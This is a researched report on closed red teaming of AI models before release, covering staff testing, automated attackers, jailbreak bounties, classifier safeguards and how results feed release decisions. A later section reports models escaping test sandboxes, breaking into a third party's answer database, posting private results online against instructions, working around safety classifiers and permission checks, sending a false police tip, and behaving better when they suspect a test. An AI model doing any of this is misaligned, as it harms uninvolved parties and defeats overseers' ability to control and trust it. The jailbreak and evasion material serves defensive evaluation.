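# Closed red teaming of AI models before release: staff testing, jailbreak bounties and release decisions

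## What is tested before release, and by whom

Red teaming is the practice of assigning people or programs to attack a system to find its weaknesses before real attackers do. Armies and computer-security firms used it long before AI companies did. Red teamers testing a language model, a program that writes text and computer code on request, try to get help that the developer wants the model to withhold, such as a recipe for a toxin or software for breaking into a bank. Much of this work happens confidentially before release. Employees, hackers competing for prizes, attack programs and invited specialists all take part. The public learns the outcome mainly from the system card, a report on the model's tests and safeguards that the company publishes with the model.

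A safeguard is anything meant to stop misuse of a model, such as training it to refuse harmful requests or restricting who may use it. A jailbreak is a way of prompting the model that gets it to do what its safeguards exist to block.

### What a model can do, and whether its safeguards hold

Capability tests measure what a model can do for an attacker with its safeguards switched off, while red-team tests measure whether an attacker can get past the safeguards once they are on. Accounts of pre-release testing often confuse the two.

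How much a model helps an attacker can depend heavily on its safeguards. In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. Fable is for the general public and has stricter safeguards in biology and cybersecurity than Mythos, which is for vetted users. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes a test in which Mythos 5.1, with safeguards off, turned known crashes in the Firefox browser into working attacks in 245 of 250 trials. The test setup lacked some of the browser's usual defences. Anthropic published no such scores for Fable 5.1. Fable's classifiers, separate automated systems that read the traffic and block what looks harmful, consistently flagged requests throughout the hacking tests. On most interfaces, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers the flagged requests instead. Anthropic therefore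 concluded that Fable 5.1 gives an attacker no more help with hacking than Opus 4.8 does.

That conclusion is valid only as long as the classifiers work. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* pointed out that without its safeguards, the earlier Fable 5 had all of Mythos's hacking ability. The same is true of its successor.

A model that refuses tasks in a capability test will score badly even if it can do them, so developers keep a "helpful-only" version that has not been trained to refuse, and often test that instead.

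How much a jailbreak matters also depends on uplift, which is how much the model adds to what an attacker could do with other available tools. In a draft scale for rating jailbreaks, Anthropic uses the example of Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. Anthropic assumes that no other tool could find the flaw that month, so a jailbreak that got a model to find it would have rated as severe. The same jailbreak would provide no uplift today because every security scanner detects the flaw.

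### The layers under attack

Refusal training is the layer of protection inside the model itself, and its failure rate is measurable. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the Astra model refused 91.5% of requests in a set of hacking jailbreaks, so about one in twelve still got past that layer. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%.

Classifiers are separate from the model they protect. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which one classifier checks the incoming request and another checks the answer as it is generated and can stop it partway. In automated tests, the guarded system refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts of types held out of its training, compared with 14% without classifiers. The classifiers increased computing by 23.7% and slightly raised refusals of ordinary traffic. In a later design, a lightweight detector checks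 the model's internal activity on every exchange and passes only suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier. Anthropic estimates that this design adds about 1% to computing.

Developers can set a classifier to block more harmless requests so that it misses fewer harmful ones. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls the band of probably harmless requests blocked for this reason a safety margin. The blocks inconvenience users with ordinary questions. In Fable 5's first days, an Understanding AI writer was switched to a weaker model for asking "What is protein?" Anthropic has since eased the blocks, and Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports the company's early figure of 55% fewer blocks for Fable 5.2 than for Fable 5.1.

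Account monitoring works more slowly. Staff and software search past traffic for patterns of misuse, so they may not stop the first harmful answer but can prevent later ones. OpenAI also applies stricter refusals to accounts it rates as higher risk. An authorised tester whose account stays open regardless of what they submit does not encounter these safeguards.

The last layer is restricted access. Anthropic gives direct access to the looser Mythos only to people and organisations it has vetted, though any Claude Enterprise customer can use the model indirectly through Claude Security, a product that scans code for flaws. OpenAI planned to give Astra's advanced hacking functions to a small group of testers first.

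Anthropic calls the combination defence in depth. Sharma and colleagues compare it to stacked slices of Swiss cheese, in which a hole in one slice is usually covered by the next. If refusal training misses one harmful request in ten, the classifiers miss one in twenty, and the misses are unrelated, one harmful request in 200 gets past both. But attackers search for wording that gets past both layers at once, so the real rate will probably be higher, and measuring it requires attacking the assembled system.

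Faults can also occur in the code that connects the layers. In a prize contest that Sharma and colleagues ran, one entry looked at first like a complete break. The classifier had flagged the harmful text, but a programming error then let up to 128 more tokens (words or pieces of words) reach the user.

### Narrow and universal jailbreaks

A narrow jailbreak unblocks only one behaviour or task, while a universal jailbreak works across many different forbidden requests without being redesigned for each. Under Sharma and colleagues' strict definition, a universal jailbreak must reliably defeat the safeguards on the vast majority of questions in a subject and draw out detailed, specific answers, which in effect gives the attacker a model with no safeguards. Anthropic counts a jailbreak as minor if it only unblocks requests in the safety margin, which were probably harmless anyway.

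Companies worry most about universal jailbreaks because serious misuse takes many steps. A novice trying to make a chemical weapon would need correct help at each stage, and one bad answer could ruin the attempt. If the novice has ten questions, a jailbreak that gets a correct answer 90% of the time will get all ten right about 35% of the time, while one that works half the time will do so about once in a thousand tries. Asking again helps only people who can tell a right answer from a wrong one, and Sharma and colleagues assume that novices mostly cannot.

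This reasoning applies less to hacking, where an attacker can run the code and see whether it works. Anthropic's draft scale partly accounts for this by letting assessors raise the rating of a narrow or unreliable jailbreak if a single result is serious enough, such as a critical, hard-to-find flaw in widely used software.

The focus on a few dangerous subjects also helps explain why jailbreaking can look easy on social media but hard in company papers. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, drew on two years of attacking models at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. On one model, the team took about five hours to find a jailbreak for biological misuse and about ten minutes to find one for other harmful material. Davies attributed the difference to where companies had concentrated their effort, though the team had still jailbroken every model it had tried.

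### From bad answers to whole systems

The first studies tried to collect bad answers. In February 2022, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, used language models to write prompts that drew harmful text out of a language model. Later that year, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic described a large study with human attackers in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*. They recruited 324 American crowdworkers and told them to get an AI assistant to say obnoxious and harmful things, without defining "harmful". At each turn, the worker picked the more harmful of two possible replies, and at the end rated the attack's success from 0 to 4.

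The workers produced 38,961 attacks, which uncovered harms ranging from offensive language to subtler unethical advice. The researchers trained a scoring model on the workers' choices and used it to make assistants safer. Assistants trained on these scores by reinforcement learning were harder to attack the larger they were, while plain models showed no such trend. The researchers acknowledged that about 50 people produced roughly 80% of the attacks and that they did not know what expertise the workers had. Expertise matters because a crowdworker can recognise an insult, but it takes a specialist to judge whether a laboratory protocol would work.

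Before GPT-4, OpenAI had used domain experts to test its image generator DALL·E 2. According to the 2023 GPT-4 technical report, more than 50 outside experts in fields such as cybersecurity, biological risk and international security attacked the model before release. OpenAI used their findings in the model's training and safeguards.

Over 2024 and 2025, the target of red teaming changed. For the contest in *Constitutional Classifiers*, Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a model with its classifiers in place, for prizes of up to $15,000. Participants all had the same ten forbidden questions, and the model's answers were judged against the detail an unguarded model would give. A single shocking reply no longer counted as a success. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) kept this approach for the successor system and reports over 1,700 hours of attacks on the whole system, with eight target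 questions.

### The usual order of work

Suppose a company is preparing to release a model called Heron. Staff begin with a threat model, a written account of who might misuse Heron and how. They choose a small extortion gang that has no expert programmers and wants to lock hospitals out of their computers, and they list twelve stages at which the gang would need help.

Next they run the capability test. A helpful-only Heron completes nine of the twelve stages on a practice network, where last year's model and free tools managed four. Someone has to judge whether that is enough to demand strong safeguards, and companies do not always say in advance what result would change their minds. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz makes this complaint about Anthropic's capability thresholds in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, though he agrees with most of the resulting decisions.

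Heron's makers train the model to refuse, build a classifier with a wide safety margin and set up monitoring. The red team then attacks these safeguards for three weeks. One tester finds a narrow jailbreak that works on a single stage. An attack program finds a far more serious technique that works on eight. Engineers repair the classifier by training it on many variants of both.

Rerunning the old attacks on the repaired system, which engineers call regression testing, shows whether the repair works against known techniques. A real attacker will look for new ones, so the red team also starts a new search. Staff then check how many routine requests from hospital technicians the repaired classifier blocks. After these tests, managers decide whether to release Heron to everyone, limit access to its hacking skills to vetted customers, or hold it back. The rules for this decision differ from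 company to company.

OpenAI followed a similar but less orderly process with Astra in late summer 2026. It found that, with the right tools and access, the model could discover and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human guidance. It delayed parts of the development and release, strengthened the safeguards, and reran the jailbreaks from earlier testing periods. On 1 September it announced that it believed the safeguards were sufficient for release, while a new wave of red teaming was still under way. OpenAI later reported in the model's system card that it had run new automated rounds to validate the improvements.

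### Who attacks, and what they see

Bounty hunters are outsiders who compete for a prize by finding and reporting a defined kind of failure. They generally see the least of any testers. They send prompts and get back an answer or a block, much as a customer would, though the contestants in *Constitutional Classifiers* also knew which ten questions they had to get the model to answer.

Operators decide what an automated attacker can access. Anthropic's "rewind-attacker" is a helpful-only language model that simulates a human red teamer. It can call the guarded model up to 400 times, receives a signal whenever the safeguards block it, and can return to an earlier point in the conversation to try a different approach.

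Invited outsiders include contracted firms, research groups and government institutes, and their access varies widely. Anthropic gives some evaluators a version of the model with harmlessness training, some a version without it, and some both. In June 2026 it promised designated US government partners early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards. Some outsiders get grey-box access, which lets them see some of the safeguards' inner workings, such as classifier verdicts, that are hidden from ordinary users. Readers of a system card need to know which question each named outsider worked on, because some assess the model's capabilities and others test its safeguards. For Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the research group METR assessed how well the underlying model could do AI research, while the firms Trajectory Labs and 10a Labs attacked Fable's safeguards.

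The company's own staff have the most access. They can see the helpful-only model, the classifiers and their training data, and the record of every earlier attack. They also do most of the testing. Anthropic, for example, ran the majority of its Fable 5.1 evaluations in-house.

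## Testing by a lab's own staff

Companies usually divide their in-house testing among several teams. At Anthropic, the Frontier Red Team measures what models can do in fields such as hacking and biology, while the researchers who build the classifiers also attack them. In October 2023, OpenAI announced a Preparedness team to handle both capability tests and internal red teaming for catastrophic risks. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a red team of experts in cybersecurity, attacks on machine learning, responsible AI and content integrity, along with multilingual specialists who knew the problems of particular markets.

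According to Google DeepMind's model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025), evaluators outside the development team run what the company calls assurance evaluations. They tell the developers their general findings but withhold the test prompts, because developers who had the prompts could train the model to pass the tests. The results go to an internal council that reviews releases. The evaluators still work for Google, so this separation does not shield them from the company's interest in releasing the model.

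In the month before it released Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the model's cybersecurity safeguards by moving people from other teams, so about half the group had worked on the safeguards for a month or less at launch. Anthropic did not say how many people were in the group, which included people who built safeguards as well as people who attacked them.

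### How Microsoft's team works

*Lessons from Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes the methods of Microsoft's AI Red Team, which the company formed in 2018. By October 2024 the team had run more than 80 operations on over 100 products, from bare models to finished applications.

The team starts with the harm a product could do in the setting where people will use it, then works backwards to attacks that could cause that harm. For every finding, it records the system, the person acting, the techniques, the weakness that let them succeed and the impact. The person acting need not be an attacker. In one operation, the testers played users in distress to see how a chatbot would respond.

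Simple attacks often worked as well as sophisticated ones. Academic researchers may use a model's internal calculations to find a damaging input, but Microsoft's testers got past the refusals of one image-reading model by putting their instructions in an image. In another test, the weakness was an outdated video-processing component, which testing the model alone would have missed.

The team uses its own open-source attack software, PyRIT, to send large numbers of prompts, and relies on people for judgements that need medical, cultural or emotional understanding. Testers and engineers work in repeated rounds of attack and repair. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe the goal as making attacks take more resources than they are worth, and they do not expect any product to become unbreakable.

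### Internal results for the Fable models

Anthropic has published some results from its own red teaming of the Fable models. For Fable 5, staff wrote hacking tasks, such as exploiting a software flaw or developing ransomware. They chose tasks that the older Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 could usually complete, so that a failure by Fable 5 would suggest its safeguards were the cause rather than a lack of skill.

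Staff then ran an early version of the rewind-attacker on the shorter tasks. This version used a helpful-only Opus 4.7 and could split a task into smaller pieces. It completed 73% of the tasks against Opus 4.7 with normal safeguards, 57% against Opus 4.8 and 5% against Fable 5. Anthropic did not consider the 5% a significant weakness, because some of the tasks were simple and had legitimate uses. Employees also searched by hand for universal jailbreaks. Anthropic's account of the test does not include the number of tasks, the hours staff spent or a separate result for the manual search.

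The 5% figure may also make the safeguards look stronger than they are. Anthropic trained Fable 5's classifiers partly on attacks from its own automated red teamers, and it built this attack program as part of the same effort to improve the classifiers. If the program resembles the ones that supplied the training data, the classifiers had already been trained on similar attacks. The UK AI Security Institute used its own methods and, within a few hours, found a jailbreak that got Fable 5 to answer single hacking questions. After about two more days, it could sometimes get several steps of an attack from the model, but it could not reliably get a complete one.

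Staff had changed the test by September, when Anthropic released Fable 5.1. They removed two tasks, added seven and ran the set eight times per model. They also upgraded the grader that detects when an attacker passes the automatic check without doing the task. The tasks now covered data theft, remote control of hijacked machines and self-copying programs, as well as ransomware and known software flaws. Because the earlier 5% figure was no longer a usable baseline, staff tested Fable 5 again with the new model. Anthropic concluded that the two were about equally robust.

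The company also said it had found no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak for Fable 5.1. On its draft scale, a critical jailbreak is universal, easy to find and easy to turn into an attack. A universal jailbreak that took experts weeks to develop would probably not be rated critical, so the statement is weaker than saying no universal jailbreak exists.

Anthropic says the safeguards on Fable 5.2, released in November, are as robust as those on Fable 5.1 although they block far fewer requests, according to Help Net Security. Mowshowitz describes the new model's cybersecurity safeguards as similar to those on Claude Opus 5.5, which scores lower on finding software flaws. The safeguards could block fewer requests and stay as robust if the classifiers have become better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, but this is less likely if Anthropic mainly narrowed the safety margin.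 Running the same attack suite on Fable 5.1 and 5.2 would help show which explanation is right.

### What employees can do that outsiders cannot

Staff can switch safeguard layers off one at a time and repeat a refused request to find out which layer blocked it, whereas an outsider may not know. Anthropic did something close to this with a benchmark in which a model tries to exploit flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web programs. With safeguards off, Mythos 5 gained full control in more than half of the test environments. With Fable 5's safeguards on, the classifiers flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after an average of 27 turns out of a possible 300, so the model had usually done some of the work before it was flagged. Nobody in this test tried to disguise the requests, so it measures detection, not resistance to jailbreaks.

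Staff can also study real traffic. To check whether Fable 5.1's classifiers blocked too much, Anthropic sampled cybersecurity sessions from users of Opus 4.7 and 4.8 and had a language model pick out the purely defensive ones. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer of these than Fable 5, though more than Opus 5. An outside tester could write defensive requests but would have to guess how real defenders phrase them.

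Employees' use of a model before release is another source of evidence. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) mentions engineers who used the models during prerelease testing to complete software migrations that were otherwise infeasible. Reviewing logs of such work can uncover behaviour that nobody thought to test for. While monitoring staff use of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic caught the model working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks. This happened in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs, and each time the model was trying to finish the user's task.

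Repairs are also quicker when a lab's own staff find the flaw. They can retrain a classifier and rerun the attack that got past it, sometimes on the same day. An outsider usually has to report the flaw and wait for the lab to fix it.

### Deadlines, shared assumptions and the employer

Staff need enough time to make use of these advantages. *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time*, a Financial Times article from April 2025, reported that OpenAI had begun giving staff and outside groups only days to assess new models, down from months. Testers had six months for GPT-4, and one of them told the newspaper that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly through automation.

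Automation partly addresses the complaint, since a program can run hundreds of attacks overnight. But it can only run tests that someone has already thought of, and probably nobody had written a test for a capability that people first notice in the second month.

The evidence since then is mixed. OpenAI delayed Astra in 2026, but it declared the safeguards sufficient before the red teaming had finished. The UK AI Security Institute described its findings on Fable 5 as interim results from a compressed testing window, and it was still working when the model came out. Frequent releases also limit how long any test can last. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, Fable 5.1 on 1 September and Fable 5.2 on 9 November. A six-month test begun on the day Fable 5 came out would have finished in December, after both newer models had been released.

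Testers share assumptions with the builders, and more time would not remove them. The same company decides what counts as misuse, trains the classifier on that definition and writes the tasks that measure it. The definition can also change between models. In June, getting Fable 5 to search source code for security flaws counted as beating a safeguard. By September, Fable 5.1 did this for any user, because Anthropic had decided that the ability helps defenders more than attackers. That may well be the right policy, but one model's jailbreak count cannot be compared directly with the next model's, because the rules for counting have changed.

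Internal testers also depend on the company for their jobs. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found violations of its policies on handling sensitive information. It denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out.

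The three researchers disputed this and accused OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said the company had objected to the way of communicating with the outside evaluator METR, and that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

Outsiders cannot tell which account is right without seeing the investigation's findings. Even if OpenAI's account is fully accurate, the dismissals could affect testing, because employees who are unsure which conversations with outside evaluators could get them fired have a reason to talk to evaluators less.

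### How instructions change what testers find

Red teams need instructions on what to look for, and the wording of those instructions matters. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, 38 manual and 190 automated. The instructions ranged from a single sentence to more than 500 words. Some defined harm category by category, while others gave no definition of a harmful answer.

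The researchers then tested the effect of these differences. They took the instructions from five real exercises, including Anthropic's 2022 study with crowdworkers, and had a language model rewrite each set for three kinds of harm (physical harm, psychological harm and loss of personal autonomy) at three levels of detail. For physical harm, the least detailed instructions named only that broad category, while the most detailed named a particular poison.

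This produced 45 sets of instructions. For each set, the same attack model wrote 100 prompts and refined them against each of five openly available models, for a total of 22,500 attacks. Another model scored the answers from 1 to 10, and 6 or more counted as a success. After the researchers removed faulty responses, 20,812 attacks remained.

| Feature of the instructions | Share of attacks that succeeded |
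|---|---|
| Detail about the harm | low 18.3%, medium 16.1%, high 17.3% |
| Length | short 18.0%, medium 14.9%, long 19.2% |
| Worked examples | with 21.7%, without 14.4% |
| Definition of harm | with 15.1%, without 18.7% |

Examples may help because they give the attacker a pattern to copy. Feffer and colleagues suggest that a formal definition may instead trigger refusals. Some effects were also larger in particular cases than on average. Against GLM-5.2, the largest of the five targets, attacks aimed at physical harm succeeded 13.9% of the time when the instructions named only the broad category, and about 5% of the time when the instructions were more specific. The researchers attribute the drop to strong refusals on well-known dangers. For psychological harm, by contrast, attacks with the most specific instructions succeeded most often across the five models.

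The evidence is stronger for the kind of harm and the level of detail, which the researchers deliberately varied, than for the examples and definitions. Those came with the five original texts, so some other property of the texts could explain the apparent effect. The attackers were AI models, so the results apply most directly to automated red teaming. Human testers might respond differently to the same wording.

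Changing the wording of the instructions moved the overall averages by a few percentage points, while Anthropic's attack program had a success rate of 57% against Opus 4.8 and 5% against Fable 5. A difference that large seems interpretable without the instructions, although Feffer and colleagues conclude that nobody can interpret a success rate without seeing them. But wording could account for a small gap between two models. It matters even more when a team reports finding nothing, because its instructions may never have mentioned the harm in question.

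### When the test itself causes harm

A model that is good at breaking into computers may also escape its test environment, especially when testers have switched off its safeguards. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* describes two cases that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026. In one, versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and of a more capable unreleased model, all without safeguards, escaped from an isolated environment during a hacking test. They broke into a database that held the test's answers and belonged to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI tools and data. The break-in harmed an uninvolved company, and it meant the score no longer showed whether the models could solve the test's problems.

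In the other case, OpenAI had told an unreleased model to keep its benchmark results private. The model hacked its way onto the internet and posted them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. OpenAI withdrew the model from internal use, improved the safeguards and later restored it. According to Transformer, the company appears to have disclosed the incident at least ten weeks after it happened.

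Outside testers had similar problems. OpenAI (2026) describes a test that the UK AI Security Institute began on 25 July. The institute had switched off the models' cybersecurity classifiers and given them internet access so that they could fetch tools as a human attacker would. It later identified 19 events in which models went beyond the scope of the test, two involving GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest another company's models. In one, GPT-5.6 Sol used an access token that another model had left in public view and registered accounts with outside services.

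The institute thinks the wording of its instructions may have contributed here, too. The instructions named the simulated networks that the models could attack, but did not explain how the models could use the open internet. The institute's security monitoring picked up unusual data transfers on 28 July, and staff contained the activity within about an hour of detecting it.

The security firm Irregular had told OpenAI's models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error left the test environment connected. The target's invented name happened to match a real web address, and a model broke into the real site, apparently mistaking it for part of the exercise.

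These disclosures affected how Anthropic assessed its own models. In September, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from a model acting against its developers' intentions from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. It also added an escape monitor to its automated attack suite.

Anthropic then found more cases of its own. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, it said Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Fortune reported that in July one model, Claude Haiku 4.5, had sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, but the police called the two-month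 delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

Anthropic described the overall impact as minimal, and it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. That makes the tests safer but less realistic, because real attackers have internet access.

Anthropic has also measured how often its models escape a test environment. Staff ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a sealed-off space for running programs. A model could solve most of them only by escaping. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 also said they suspected a test more often than any other recent Claude model, which Anthropic says makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. Some of the apparent improvement may therefore come from models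 behaving better when they suspect a test.

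## Bounties for universal jailbreaks

A company's own testers share many of its assumptions, so companies also offer bounties to outsiders. Software firms have long paid outsiders to report security flaws. Since 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI have run bounties for universal jailbreaks, and most of these bounties concern biological and chemical weapons.

### Questions, marking and admission

Anthropic's *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program* announced the first of these bounties in summer 2024. The company invited researchers to attack safeguards it had not yet deployed, and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got the model to answer a set number of harmful questions.

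The organisers choose the questions in advance so that every contestant faces the same test. Sharma and colleagues, who ran the first bounty, chose ten on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. More than 30 reports contained a passing answer to the easiest question, but only four contained one to the hardest. A company could therefore make its safeguards look stronger or weaker by choosing different questions. Sharma and colleagues recommend questions that a real attacker would need answered.

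Grading is mostly automatic. A model without safeguards answers each question several times, and a language model turns the recurring points into a rubric. A grader model then counts how many of those points appear in a contestant's answer. In the first bounty, an answer passed if it scored at least half the unguarded model's average. For example, if the unguarded model averaged ten points out of twelve, a contestant needed five.

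Contestants can exploit a rubric like this. Many of the best-scoring reports in the first bounty came from people who had reworded a question until it looked harmless, or who had got the model to write answers so long that they hit the listed points. One answer covered eight of the twelve points, although it described a legitimate industrial process and would have been less useful to an attacker than the unguarded model's answer. Sharma and colleagues concluded that contestants had targeted the marking, the weakest part of the system.

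About 800 people applied to the first bounty. Anthropic used its model Claude 3 Opus to score most applicants' answers for effort, skill and ethics, and invited 405 people to take part through HackerOne, a company that runs bounties for others. OpenAI has asked applicants for their affiliation, a brief track record and a 150-word plan, and it also invites people from its own list of trusted biology red-teamers. Vetting makes it less likely that a contestant will misuse a jailbreak, but real attackers may have skills or methods that the selected contestants lack.

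A bounty can influence a release decision only if it produces results before the release. Anthropic's first bounty tested safeguards that were still in development. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) and *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) tested models that had already been released, so they were too late to inform those release decisions, but they could still lead to repairs or help with the next model's safeguards.

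### When a jailbreak counts as universal

The pass mark for a universal jailbreak differs from one bounty to the next.

| Bounty | Questions | What a universal jailbreak had to do |
|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues, 2024 | 10 | Answer all ten, each with at least half the unguarded model's score |
| Anthropic, public demo, February 2025 | 8 | Answer all eight in detail with one technique, without substantial changes between questions |
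| *Constitutional Classifiers++*, 2026 | 8 | Answer all eight, each with at least half the unguarded model's score |
| OpenAI, GPT-5, 2025 | 10 | Answer all ten with one prompt, from a clean chat, without triggering moderation |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5, 2026 | 5 | Answer all five under the same conditions |

A test with fewer questions is easier to pass. If a jailbreak has an independent 80% chance of getting an answer to each question, it would get answers to all the questions in a ten-question test about 11% of the time, an eight-question test about 17% of the time and a five-question test about 33% of the time. A jailbreak that won the GPT-5.5 bounty might therefore have failed a ten-question version of the same test.

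OpenAI is stricter about method, and a contestant who needs a different prompt for each question does not win the main prize, even if the model answers them all. Someone trying to make a weapon would not care how many prompts it took. OpenAI partly allowed for this in the GPT-5 round by offering a smaller prize to the first team that got the model to answer all ten questions using several prompts.

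Requiring every answer also lets the hardest question decide the result. Sharma and colleagues' definition requires answers to only the "vast majority" of questions in a subject, but their bounty required all ten. A technique that answered nine would arguably have met the definition and still failed the test. To address this, the later Anthropic researchers also counted "high-risk" jailbreaks, which pass on more than five questions out of eight. Anthropic's draft severity scale replaces the yes-or-no result with a grade based partly on how many distinct tasks a jailbreak unblocks.

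### The first bounty

Anthropic invited 405 people. Sharma and colleagues counted 183 of them as active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and the classifiers blocked them at least three times. Contestants filed 113 reports over about two months. The organisers set aside 28, mostly because they were not applicable or were off topic.

None of the remaining 85 reports answered all ten questions with at least half the detail of the unguarded model's answers, though nine answered more than six. When the researchers required the same detail as the unguarded model, the best report answered five questions, and the most successful contestant answered six across all their reports. Anthropic paid $95,000 in total because the rules also rewarded partial success.

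The organisers could not watch contestants work, so they estimated the hours worked from usage logs. They divided time into equal blocks and counted a contestant as working throughout any block in which that person sent at least one query. With ten-minute blocks, for example, someone who sent queries at 10:01, 10:04 and 10:32 would be counted as working for 20 minutes. To choose the block length, they surveyed 69 contestants about their hours and picked the length whose estimates best matched their answers. They paid $50 for each response and told respondents that the payment did not depend on the hours they reported.

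This gave a mean estimate of 4,720 hours, or about 26 for each active contestant, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. The paper's summary uses the low end of that range, "over 3,000 hours". Automated queries could inflate the estimate, but leaving out the fastest traffic changed the mean by less than 150 hours. A bigger uncertainty is whether contestants remembered their hours correctly. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that contestants may have overstated their hours, which would make the estimate too high.

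The researchers also replayed a random tenth of the contestants' queries against different versions of the system. A model with no safeguards gave a passing answer 16% of the time, and refusal training lowered this only to 14%. Adding a classifier on requests lowered it to 2%, and adding a second classifier on answers lowered it to 0.5%. The 16% rate was surprisingly low for a model that refuses nothing, probably because contestants had changed the questions so much to get past the classifiers that the model's answers no longer met the rubric.

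The classifiers provided most of the protection, but they were far too strict for a product. The prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. The bounty showed that a classifier this strict could hold off 183 motivated people for two months.

### The February 2025 demo

Anthropic then built a usable version by training the classifiers from a smaller model, greatly expanding the description of what they should allow, and resetting the thresholds for blocking. The updated system covered chemical weapons and raised refusals on Claude.ai by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant in the sample of 5,000 conversations.

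From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic let the public try to jailbreak a demo with eight questions about chemical weapons. The demo seems to have used the updated system, since both dealt with the same subject and Anthropic later attributed the refusal figure and the demo's result to the same generation of classifiers. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chat interactions. All 339 passed the first question, which suggests that Anthropic didn't count people who tried but never passed it.

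Nobody passed all eight questions in the first five days, but four teams or individuals did on the sixth and seventh. One of them, the team of Altynbek Ismailov and Salia Asanova, used a jailbreak that Anthropic judged universal. Another winner's technique was borderline universal, because it needed substantial changes for some questions and the attacker had to supply parts of the answer to the last one. According to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*, the other two passed with several separate jailbreaks.

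The prototype probably held partly because it refused far more often than the usable system, which broke after a similar number of hours. But the two contests also differed in other ways. The demo had more participants, fewer questions and only one subject. Its automatic grader also told participants whether each answer was detailed enough, so they could adjust their attacks and try again at once, whereas contestants in the first bounty got one retry for each report.

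Anthropic argues that the demo was easier than a real attack for two reasons. A criminal has no grader and would have to follow the instructions to find out whether they were right. Anthropic would also watch for accounts that repeatedly set off the classifiers and could update the classifiers after a successful jailbreak, but it left them unchanged during the demo. Both points are reasonable, though an attacker with some training in chemistry would need the grader less than a novice.

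The grader also had faults, refusing to mark about 1% of submissions overall and about 10% on the fourth question. Anthropic found that 0.26% of submissions would have had a different outcome with a better grader. Most users ran the grader again, and the company re-marked the work of two people who had passed the seventh question but not the eighth.

### Larger prizes and better classifiers

In May 2025, Anthropic (2025) opened another private bounty, with prizes of up to $25,000, for universal jailbreaks against updated classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The company had not yet deployed these classifiers and wanted to test them for the stricter protections it planned for more capable models. The bounty ended on 18 May. Four days later, Anthropic moved the participants to a new programme that tested the classifiers on Claude Opus 4.

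The announcement contains no results, but some may appear in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, which describes tests of four systems, with top prizes of $25,000 to $35,000. The oldest system guarded Claude 3.7 Sonnet with separate classifiers for requests and answers. If the test of that system was the May bounty, contestants did break the system.

| System | Queries | High-risk jailbreaks | High-risk jailbreaks per 1,000 queries | Universal jailbreaks |
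|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 4 |
| One classifier that reads both together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 1 |
| Cheap classifier first, stronger one if needed | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | None with full detail |
| Final system, with a detector inside the model | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | None |

The people who found the four universal jailbreaks against the oldest system reported spending an average of 27 hours. The one against the second system took 100 hours. Contestants spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system, and the single high-risk jailbreak took 30 hours to find.

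These results suggest that the classifiers improved, but the improvement from the third system to the final one is uncertain. At the third system's rate, 198,000 queries would have produced one or two high-risk jailbreaks, and contestants found one in the final system. Anthropic also changed the test for the last two systems, replacing four of the eight questions, altering the prizes, and giving contestants practice questions with their rubrics. The researchers counted only queries from people whose requests the classifiers refused more than 5% of the time, because some participants might have been using their free access for ordinary work.

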